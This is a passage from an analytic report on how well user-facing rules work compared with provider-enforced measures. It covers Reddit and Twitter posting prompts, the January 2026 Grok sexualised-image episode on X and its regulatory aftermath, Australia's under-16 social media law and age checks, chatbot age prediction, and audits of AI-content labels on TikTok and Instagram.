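| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Posts removed | 30,232 | 21,995 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

The share of posts that survived rose by about nine percentage points, close to the improvement in r/science. This time the number of removed posts fell too, by 27%, because people submitted fewer posts. On net, about 85% of the fall in removals corresponds to posts that people never submitted, and 15% to additional posts that survived. Post Guidance seems to have prevented more bad posts than it helped people fix.

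Part of that effect came from the software blocking posts, which is a provider-side measure, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the block from that of the message. Post Guidance worked about equally well for newcomers and for people who had recently visited the subreddit. Some of the recent visitors had probably forgotten or overlooked a rule, since they should have benefited less than newcomers if ignorance were the only problem.

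Instructions that help some users comply can also show others how to avoid detection. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators did not change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Some people gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others learned from the message which word was forbidden and added punctuation to get it past the filter. In support of this, people who submitted posts with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators than people who submitted posts without it. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the feature affected who submitted a post.

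### Messages that failed

Other reminders have had no measurable effect on harmful behaviour. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. The messages included appeals to social norms, empathy and reputation, and none significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. In *Contributions to reducing online gender harassment*, Whiley, Walasek and Juanchich (2022) wrote two tweets to reduce sexist harassment, one based on social norms and the other on empathy, and call both "tried-and-failed techniques".

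Timing may explain part of the difference. Celadin and colleagues showed their message when people entered the feed, whereas Twitter and Reddit intervened while people were writing. The imitation feed also had no moderators who might remove something the participant cared about. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including the behaviour they measured, so they do not show that timing or enforcement was responsible.

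### How many people break the rules

A warning shown to everyone makes the most sense when many people each break the rules occasionally. If a few people are responsible for most violations, the warning mainly interrupts people who were already following the rules.

In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) analysed 18 months of comments using an algorithm that scores toxicity. Only 3.1% of accounts posted a comment that scored above their strict threshold. These accounts wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, but fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic. Banning them all would remove much ordinary conversation.

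The 3.1% figure depends heavily on the threshold. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data with looser thresholds in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*.

| Minimum toxicity score (out of 1) | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

The lower rows probably overstate how many people are abusive. When Kumar and colleagues hand-checked comments from accounts that had never reached 0.9, only 29% of those the algorithm flagged at a threshold of 0.8 were toxic. The top row understates the number, because its strict threshold misses many toxic comments. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) similarly found that most Twitter users had low average toxicity but a significant fraction posted at least some toxic content.

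Even among rule-breakers, some break the rules much more often than others. In the control group of the Twitter experiment, the 62% of users who wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt accounted for 30% of such replies, while the 9% who wrote five or more accounted for about 34%. The heaviest offenders' real share was probably larger, since no user could have more than two qualifying replies a day.

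This 9% accounted for a third of the breaches. These frequent offenders were about as likely as the others to revise or cancel at their first prompt, so a person who often breaks a rule won't necessarily ignore a reminder. But they see the prompt more often, and it loses its effect with repetition.

Kumar and colleagues recommend different measures for occasional and serial offenders. They class 71% of the abusive accounts as occasional offenders, who might respond to a warning, and 4.3% as serial offenders, who need something stricter. They also attribute 71% of toxic comments to the occasional group. That is hard to reconcile with the classification, since it would mean that occasional offenders wrote as many toxic comments on average as the other abusive accounts. The recommendation is sensible even if the comment figure is wrong, but it requires a platform to track individual behaviour.

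### Public forums and private AI chats

These experiments all concerned social media, and their results may not carry over to a private conversation with a chatbot. Timing is the easiest condition to reproduce. A chatbot could display a rule when a request comes close to breaking it, much as Twitter and Reddit did, instead of relying on terms the user accepted months earlier.

The social part is harder to reproduce in a private chat. A newcomer to r/science is joining a group, and other people will see what they write. Someone using a chatbot alone has no other members to impress or annoy and doesn't see how anyone else behaves. A provider could tell users what most people do, but they would have to take its word for it, and other users still wouldn't see what they write.

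Enforcement also works differently in a chatbot than on Reddit. Removing a comment takes away its audience, and reaching that audience is usually the reason for writing it. The nearest equivalent in a chat is a refusal, which can be faster and more certain than removal by a human moderator. But the user can rephrase the request in private as many times as they like, and Post Guidance shows how an explanation can help them do so. If the chatbot complies, the user keeps the answer even if the provider later closes the account.

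Moderators in r/science could also see violations directly, because the comments themselves broke the rules. A chatbot provider often sees only the preparation for a violation. A request for a friendly letter asking for money may come from a charity or a fraudster, and a realistic picture may be harmless until someone posts it without an AI label. A reminder in the chat doesn't let the provider check how the letter or picture is used afterwards.

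Twitter designed its prompt for people who were angry and might regret their words a minute later. Some angry people probably ask a chatbot to help them write a cruel message, and a pause might help them. A pause is less likely to stop a student who has calmly decided to pass off a chatbot's essay as her own, or to make an employee check an answer he already trusts.

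## Grok image editing on X: warning users and restricting the tool

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that anyone can call into a public discussion. In January 2026, X responded to a wave of sexualised images made by Grok, first by warning users and then, less than two weeks later, by restricting the tool. Other things were also changing in that time, so the episode is an imperfect comparison of a measure that depends on users with measures that the provider controls.

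### From the edit button to the restrictions

In August 2025, xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" that could produce photorealistic nudity, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). An "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on X followed in late December, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Previously, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the person, generate the image in private and publish it elsewhere. Grok reduced these steps to one public request, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*.

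Users asked Grok to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and that interest rose sharply that day. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put people in bikinis.

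On 3 January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner, *Grok produces sexualised photos of women and minors for users on X*, 2026). Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of women on request.

On 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. X then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, on 14 January according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That block did not cover Grok's app or website.

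### Two estimates of the number of images

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted on X, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted by Grok | Over 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
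| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. In the nine days before 31 December, Grok had posted 311,762 images, so output rose about fourteenfold. One AI model identified images of women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand.

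CCDH drew a random sample and classified it with AI assistance and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It found 12,995 sexualised images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*) and scaled that count up to the whole period. It did the same with 101 sexualised images of children to estimate a total of about 23,000. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images, each representing about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

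The different dates explain little of the gap between the two totals, since 41% of 4.6 million is only 1.9 million. A larger part comes from the newspaper counting only images of women. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a study of about 20,000 Grok images, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same proportion held in CCDH's sample, sexualised images of women would make up about 53% of it. The remaining 12-point difference from the newspaper's 41% probably reflects different standards. The newspaper called its estimate conservative, while CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

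Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the newspaper's figure came from separate work and, though lower, is still close to two million.

AI Forensics collected its images between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge, and 53% of them already showed people in minimal attire. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the sexualised share seems to have been about as high before the surge as during it. The number of requests grew, and breaches multiplied with it, as in the argument from scale. A change in users' behaviour is very unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase in a week.

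### What happened after the warning

The New York Times' total doesn't show whether the warning failed, because the nine days it covers began before the warning and ended after it.

The best count after the warning comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who monitored the Grok account for 24 hours early in the week of 5 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, more than four times Grok's daily average for images of every kind before the surge, so demand had clearly not collapsed. The newspaper's estimate averages about 8,300 sexualised images an hour over its nine days. Oh's number may be lower because requests had begun to fall, or only because she used a different definition. Reuters' count from the day before the warning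 can't show which, because it covered ten minutes and only one kind of request.

The warning did not stop the images. It may have reduced their number, but X warned everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to test this.

The warning covered only illegal content, so the counts also don't measure compliance with it. A picture of an adult in a bikini can be humiliating and still be legal in many places, and laws were changing. In England and Wales, for example, a specific offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake came into force only on 6 February, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A user could have read the warning, decided that it didn't apply to bikini images, and kept making them.

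Unlike the message r/science showed people who were about to comment, X's warning also didn't list the specific content that was forbidden. X made a general threat while its own tool kept fulfilling the requests, and its owner had just joined in the joking.

### What the restrictions changed

After the first restriction, AI Forensics repeated its measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Conger and colleagues report that limiting the tool to paying users also significantly reduced the total number of images. If both the share and the total fell, the number of minimal-attire images on X must have dropped by more than four-fifths.

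Fading interest could account for some of that, since a fad for undressing people in pictures may die out faster than ordinary picture editing, which would lower the share as well as the total. AI Forensics took its second sample on the day of the block and the day before, so the block can't explain the whole fall unless X had introduced it earlier without announcing it. Limiting the tool to paying users may have deterred misuse as well as reducing use, since people who have given a company their payment details have more reason to take its threats seriously.

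Grok's responses to individual requests are better evidence. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced some similar pictures. A decline in public interest would reduce the number of requests, but it would not make the tool refuse them. The block therefore worked on X, at least in part, although nobody can say how much of the overall fall it caused.

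The restriction had no effect outside X. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce images far more explicit than those from Grok on X, including full nudity. People can use both in private, so researchers could not count the images made there, and some of the demand may have moved there from X. Even if it did, the restriction had some value for the people depicted, because Grok was no longer publishing the pictures where their friends and colleagues could see them.

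Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing some intimate imagery of real people on X. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, of which 50,041 contained a Grok-made image that they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. That is about 3% of the 50,041 conversations, with or without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

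The 65% and 3% figures cannot be used to measure a fall in abuse, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person. They also excluded 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, some of which X may have removed. Cases still appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day their share exceeded 6%.

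A small group of users was responsible for most of the confirmed cases. The cases involved 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for an image. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth, about 34 cases each in the sample alone. More than a month after the restrictions, the remaining problem seemed to come less from many people following a trend than from a determined minority, whom rules are least likely to influence.

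### Whether X punished anyone

Such users should have been easy to find because they made their requests publicly under their account names. Yet on 12 January the law professor Wayne Unger wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner that it was unclear what action, if any, X had taken against users.

In India, the government ordered X to take corrective action and report back within 72 hours. X then blocked 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts, according to government sources cited in NDTV's *X Blocks Posts, Deletes Accounts In Big Move Over Grok Obscenity*. Coverage of the episode includes no comparable figure from X for the rest of the world, and the 600 deletions are hard to interpret without knowing how many users broke the rules. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

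Legal action came later, in the most serious cases. In June, prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a man over more than 30 images of child sexual abuse. CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* reports that the investigation began with tips from xAI itself to the American clearing house for such material. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for breaching its terms of service. Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* describes the suit as one of the first by a technology company against a user accused of making explicit content with AI. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) summarises a similar suit in August against an Arkansas photographer who faces over 200 criminal charges.

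The threat was real, but these penalties came too late to influence anyone in early January. The South Carolina suit also raises doubts about deterrence. xAI alleges that the man uploaded photos to two accounts from 8 December to 18 February, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. If that is right, he continued after the warning and both restrictions.

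### Who is responsible

In its warning, X put the responsibility on the people who write the prompts, and xAI does the same in its lawsuits by relying on its terms of service. When X announced the block in January, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. There is a reasonable argument for holding users responsible, since they chose the victims and somebody who asks for a sexual picture of a colleague knows what they are doing. British law now makes the request itself an offence.

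Critics reply that X built the tool and could have made it refuse. Unger argues that X knowingly or negligently failed to install safeguards, and calls the images a predictable result of combining lax moderation with powerful AI. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit research group, analyses 1,625 abusive requests collected on 7 January and argues that many were repetitive enough for the provider to block.

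Vergnolle (2026) adds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had a legal duty to look for the danger in advance. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms in the EU to assess and reduce the risks of their services. None of the three annual reports X had published under the Act assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

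Both positions can be right about blame, since a user can be guilty of a crime that a company carelessly made easy. The critics have the stronger case on prevention, because X blocked the bikini requests in mid-January and has not explained why it could not have done so before releasing the edit button.

Legislators have put duties on both users and companies. America's Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of others without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, though Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

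### The official investigations

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. The investigation therefore covers X but not the separate Grok app and website, which the January restrictions did not cover either. Ofcom also planned to use its own accounts to test Grok on X in February and March.

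Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. As of that update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any breach and let X respond. It promised another update by the end of the year.

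The European Commission opened its own formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle described American pressure on European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly.

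## Minimum ages for social media and chatbots

Most social media services have long set a minimum age of 13 and enforced it by asking new users for their date of birth. The age comes from a 1998 US privacy law that requires a parent's consent before a company collects a younger child's personal data. Like a creator's own AI label on a post, a typed birth date is a *self-declaration*, an unchecked statement by the user, and children below the minimum age have an obvious reason to lie.

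The alternative is *age assurance*, which is any method a service uses to estimate or verify a user's age instead of taking their word for it. Australia has required it of large social media platforms since December 2025, and some chatbot companies have adopted it too.

### False birth dates

Ofcom reported in 2022 that a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were listed as 18 or over. Among children aged 8 to 12 who used social media, 60% had their own profile, although most platforms required users to be at least 13. Many had set it up with a parent's help, so parents were not a reliable check on the birth date. Some parents presumably thought the rule was too strict for their child.

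A false age on an account also increases as the child gets older. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from Australia's online safety regulator, gives the example of a child who claims to be 14 when she is 12. Two years later she is 14 but the platform lists her as 16, so if the country raises its minimum age to 16, she meets it without lying again.

### Australia's under-16 law

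Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety considers that it covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents. Platforms can choose their own methods, but eSafety's guidance says they can't rely on self-declared age alone.

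In theory, this replaces a measure that depends on users with one that providers carry out. To see what happened in practice, eSafety recruited a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, shortly before the law took effect. It surveyed 1,021 of the children again in March and April 2026. The main analysis in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the earlier and later answers of the 803 who were still under 16.

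| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, though the fall on Instagram was not statistically significant. Roughly seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterward, and 5% of all the children had an account after the law but not before. About three in five used social media at least daily, the same as before.

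The survey has no comparison group of children unaffected by the law. Children were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so ownership might have risen without the law. On the other hand, some children may have been reluctant to admit to an account they were no longer supposed to have.

In January and February 2026, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. The share who said their child had a social media account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it, a much larger drop than children later reported. The surveys covered different ages, but parents may also have been unaware of some accounts. In the evaluation, among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

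### An independent study of teenagers

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents who were between 12 and 16 when the law began. Three months later, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

Barnes and colleagues also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, and only the younger one is subject to the law. A sudden jump in social media use at age 16 would therefore suggest that the law was working, but they found no clear jump.

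That doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a very large difference, with 90% using social media daily on one side of the birthday and 45% on the other. The simpler before-and-after figures hint at an effect, since daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The participants were volunteers, some recruited through social media advertisements, so they may have been keener users than most.

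### Millions of removals and widespread use

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to figures that eSafety legally required them to provide. By early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. Even in a country of Australia's size, platforms can remove five million accounts while most young account holders keep theirs.

The main reason is that platforms count accounts, while the surveys count children. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a plan for another study, estimated that account closures would affect about 1,194,000 young people. The removals therefore average nearly four accounts per affected young person. If 1,000 children each had five accounts and platforms removed four from each child, the platforms could truthfully report removing 4,000 accounts, or 80% of the total, but every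 child would still have one.

Some of the removed accounts were also inactive. eSafety wanted platforms to remove these so that children couldn't switch to them. In other cases, a single login covered several of a company's services, and the company restricted one that the child had never tried to use. Removals like these can increase the total without changing what any child does.

The evaluation found the same gap in children's own reports. Of the children who had an account before the law, 34.7% said they had lost at least one because of it, but only about a quarter had none left. Most of the children with none left still used a restricted platform, since anyone can watch YouTube without logging in and children can borrow a relative's account. The law restricts accounts, so this use doesn't break it.

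### Children whom platforms did not ask

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why they had been able to keep them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
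| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |

In the earlier survey, 66.8% of parents whose child still had an account also said that the platform had not yet asked to verify the child's age. The Australian figures are therefore weak evidence that children will defy an age rule that a platform checks, because many of these children did not have to evade a check to keep their accounts. One parent said that her daughter's accounts had stayed open even though the girl had signed up with her real date of birth.

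The figures are better evidence about self-declaration. The 37.1% with a listed age of 16 or over are roughly one in six of all the children surveyed. That fraction doesn't measure how many children lie when a platform asks for their age, because children who had given their real age were more likely to lose their accounts. Children who hadn't given their real age are therefore overrepresented among those who kept their accounts.

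A child may also be wrong about whether a platform has checked her age. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to look for clues to age in posts and profiles, such as birthday parties or school grades. If the software wrongly concluded that a child was 16, she could truthfully say that nobody had asked her age. eSafety also has a stake in the answer, because it is building a legal case against some of the platforms.

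Barnes and colleagues have no such interest, and their results partly support eSafety's. About two-thirds of the under-16s using their own accounts had met some kind of age check, but the most common kind only asked them to state their age. Between 13% and 27%, depending on the age group, had been asked for a selfie. A market research survey by the company Pureprofile found that only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to check their age, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Close to half of those children said the scan had classified them as over 16.

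That last figure is the closest to a failure rate for the checks themselves, and it is high, but it comes from children's own accounts in a commercial survey. eSafety says that facial age estimation works well for people far from the age threshold but makes more mistakes with children close to 16. At least one platform nevertheless invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. This gave children who had answered truthfully a reason to change their answer, and eSafety considered it obvious that many would try to pass the check.

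### Families who complied without a check

The law changed some behaviour without any check. When eSafety asked parents why their child no longer had a particular account, 43.6% said the platform had closed it, 36.3% said the child had, and 26.6% said a parent had. Parents could give more than one answer, and some may have given their children too much credit. Even so, a good part of the early decline seems to have come from families who followed a rule that carried no penalty for them.

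Children's beliefs about their peers also changed. The share who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The law may have changed what children thought was normal, as Matias suggested the pinned message did in r/science. But r/science had moderators to back up its message, whereas an Australian child who closes her account and sees that her friends have kept theirs may well open another.

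### Enforcement against the platforms

In March 2026, eSafety announced that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, to win a case it has to prove that a platform failed to put appropriate systems and processes in place. Showing that children still have accounts isn't enough. A court would consider what steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost.

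eSafety had hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In June, the government instead proposed doubling the maximum fine from A$49.5 million and giving eSafety more power to demand evidence, including from app stores and age-checking companies, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The changes have since become law, and the maximum is now A$109.2 million, as reported in InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). On 20 October, the communications minister said she expected eSafety to take all five services to the Federal Court, but it had not yet filed a case.

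The platforms maintain that they follow the law. By Meta's own count in August, the company had blocked over 750,000 accounts in Australia. It argues that app stores or operating systems should check a user's age once and pass the result to every app. This has some merit, since a child would then face the same check everywhere. But eSafety found in March that some platforms had not started using the age information Apple already offered, and some of these platforms had spent years calling for app stores to do more.

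In November, Australia's High Court heard challenges to the law by Reddit and by the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group which argues that the law infringes young people's freedom of political communication (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

Further surveys should show whether more age checks reduce account ownership. eSafety scheduled surveys for June and July 2026 and for November and December, and Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December. If platforms begin to check most children's ages and account ownership barely changes, that will be much stronger evidence that age rules fail even when platforms enforce them.

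### Minimum ages for chatbots

ChatGPT and other general chatbots are not among the ten platforms on eSafety's list. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, which those who lost social media accounts could have turned to instead. The share of children using messaging at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%.

Chatbot companies set their own minimum ages. Anthropic's is 18, while OpenAI's is 13, with a parent's permission required for users under 18. Younger children use these tools anyway. Ofcom reported in 2023 that 40% of British internet users aged 7 to 12 had used generative AI. That figure covers every kind of AI tool, including some that allow children, so it doesn't measure how many children broke a minimum-age rule. Google, for example, began opening its Gemini chatbot in 2025 to under-13s whose parents set up and supervise their accounts.

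Companies came under pressure to do more after families sued over the deaths of teenagers who had talked at length with chatbots. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, had allowed users from the age of 13. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age assurance to enforce the new limit.

OpenAI still allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but treats them differently from adults. In January 2026 it began using *age prediction*, software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on the user's stated age and on patterns such as how long the account has existed and when the person is usually active. If the software estimates that a user is probably a minor, ChatGPT applies extra protections, for example against graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult misclassified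 as a minor can prove their age to an outside company, for instance with a selfie.

Age prediction has an advantage over asking for a birth date because a teenager can't defeat it just by typing a different year. Being identified as a minor also has milder consequences on ChatGPT than under Australia's rules. A correctly identified 15-year-old can still get homework help, so she has less reason to hide her age than a child who would lose her account. Character.AI's rule removes the main thing many teenagers used it for, which gives them a stronger motive to pass as adults.

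### Adults misjudged as minors

OpenAI did not publish an error rate when it introduced age prediction. A single rate would not have been enough, because the system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and reducing one error usually increases the other. OpenAI said it would apply the under-18 protections when it was unsure, which protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

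Because most users are adults, age-detection software that wrongly flags even a small percentage of them as minors can affect many people. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18. If its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it wrongly flags 4.5 million people.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
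| Minors | 9 million | 1 million |
| Adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |

A third of the people the software treats as minors would be adults, and a million minors would still get the adult version. If the company made the software stricter to identify those minors, it would restrict more adults.

In Australia, eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but it did not find a widespread problem on any platform. Platforms that ask few people to prove their age will wrongly exclude few people, so the number of mistakes could grow if eSafety gets them to check more.

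### Privacy

One objection to age assurance is that a service has to check its older users to find its young ones. Reddit has raised privacy in its case against the Australian law. The objection may be stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post in public, and software that estimates age from behaviour has to analyse how people use the service.

Proving one's age can mean giving a company a face scan or an identity document, and companies sometimes fail to protect this data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so the check could have harmed people who had been honest about it.

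Australian law tries to limit the danger by barring platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. Meta proposes checking age in the app store or operating system, which could also reduce the number of companies that hold the documents. But this would give Apple and Google more power over who can use which apps, and a shared family tablet might report a parent's age when a child is using it.

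## Asking creators to label AI-generated posts

An *AI label* shows viewers that AI made or altered the content of a social media post. Creators can declare that they used AI, usually by switching on a setting in the upload form, and the platform accepts this declaration without checking it, as platforms long did with birth dates. The platform can also add the label itself if it finds a signal that the AI tool left in the file or if its own software classifies the content as AI-made.

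One signal is a line that some tools write into the file's *metadata*, the descriptive information stored with the picture. Other tools attach Content Credentials, a signed record of the file's origin that follows a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image that Google's software can detect. LeeYouk (2026) notes in *Unspectacular Feed* that a screenshot can lose the metadata and that editing can weaken a watermark.

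Creators nearly always know whether AI was involved in a post but may prefer not to say, while platforms have less reason to keep quiet but often don't know.

### What the platforms require

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly described how they handled AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the largest platforms in August 2026. All four let creators label their own posts, but X doesn't require them to.

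| Platform | What creators must label | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 82% |
| X | Nothing, though X bans some kinds of manipulated media | 100% |

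TikTok also accepts a clear caption, watermark or sticker in place of its official label.

An unlabelled AI post does not always break these rules. An AI-made cartoon doesn't need a label on any of the four platforms, and a photorealistic still image doesn't need one on Instagram. The audits described below therefore only approximate a compliance rate.

### What creators did in 2025

AI Forensics, the group that sampled Grok's images, ran two audits of AI labels in 2025. For the first, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland in June for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump. They examined the top 30 results for each search and judged by eye which posts contained AI imagery. About a quarter of the TikTok results did, and most of that imagery was photorealistic.

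On TikTok, 58% of AI-generated posts had no label or other disclosure on 16 June, and 41% had none ten days later. Creators had added all but one of the labels. On Instagram, three of 13 AI-generated posts had a label.

The TikTok sample contained only 140 different AI videos, so the rates varied widely between searches. In the second round, about 62% of the AI posts in the Spanish results had a label or disclosure, compared with about 23% in the Polish results. The difference between types of video is more informative. Creators disclosed AI in 53% of the videos made entirely with it but in only 17% of those that mixed AI and ordinary footage.

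The second audit, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), covered 354 TikTok accounts that post AI videos in bulk, often with automated tools. The researchers followed the accounts for a month from 13 August and reported the label status of about 25,000 posts.

| How the post disclosed AI | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 55.4% |
| The creator's official label | 30.3% |
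| The creator's words or hashtags in the description | 11.7% |
| TikTok's own label | 1.4% |
| Not at all, and TikTok's system had marked the post as not AI-made | 1.2% |

Creators therefore disclosed AI in about 42% of posts, and TikTok added very few labels itself. In late 2025, TikTok said 1.3 billion posts on the platform carried an AI label. If only about half of its AI posts were labeled, as in these audits, more than a billion were not. This is a rough guess, because neither sample represents TikTok as a whole.

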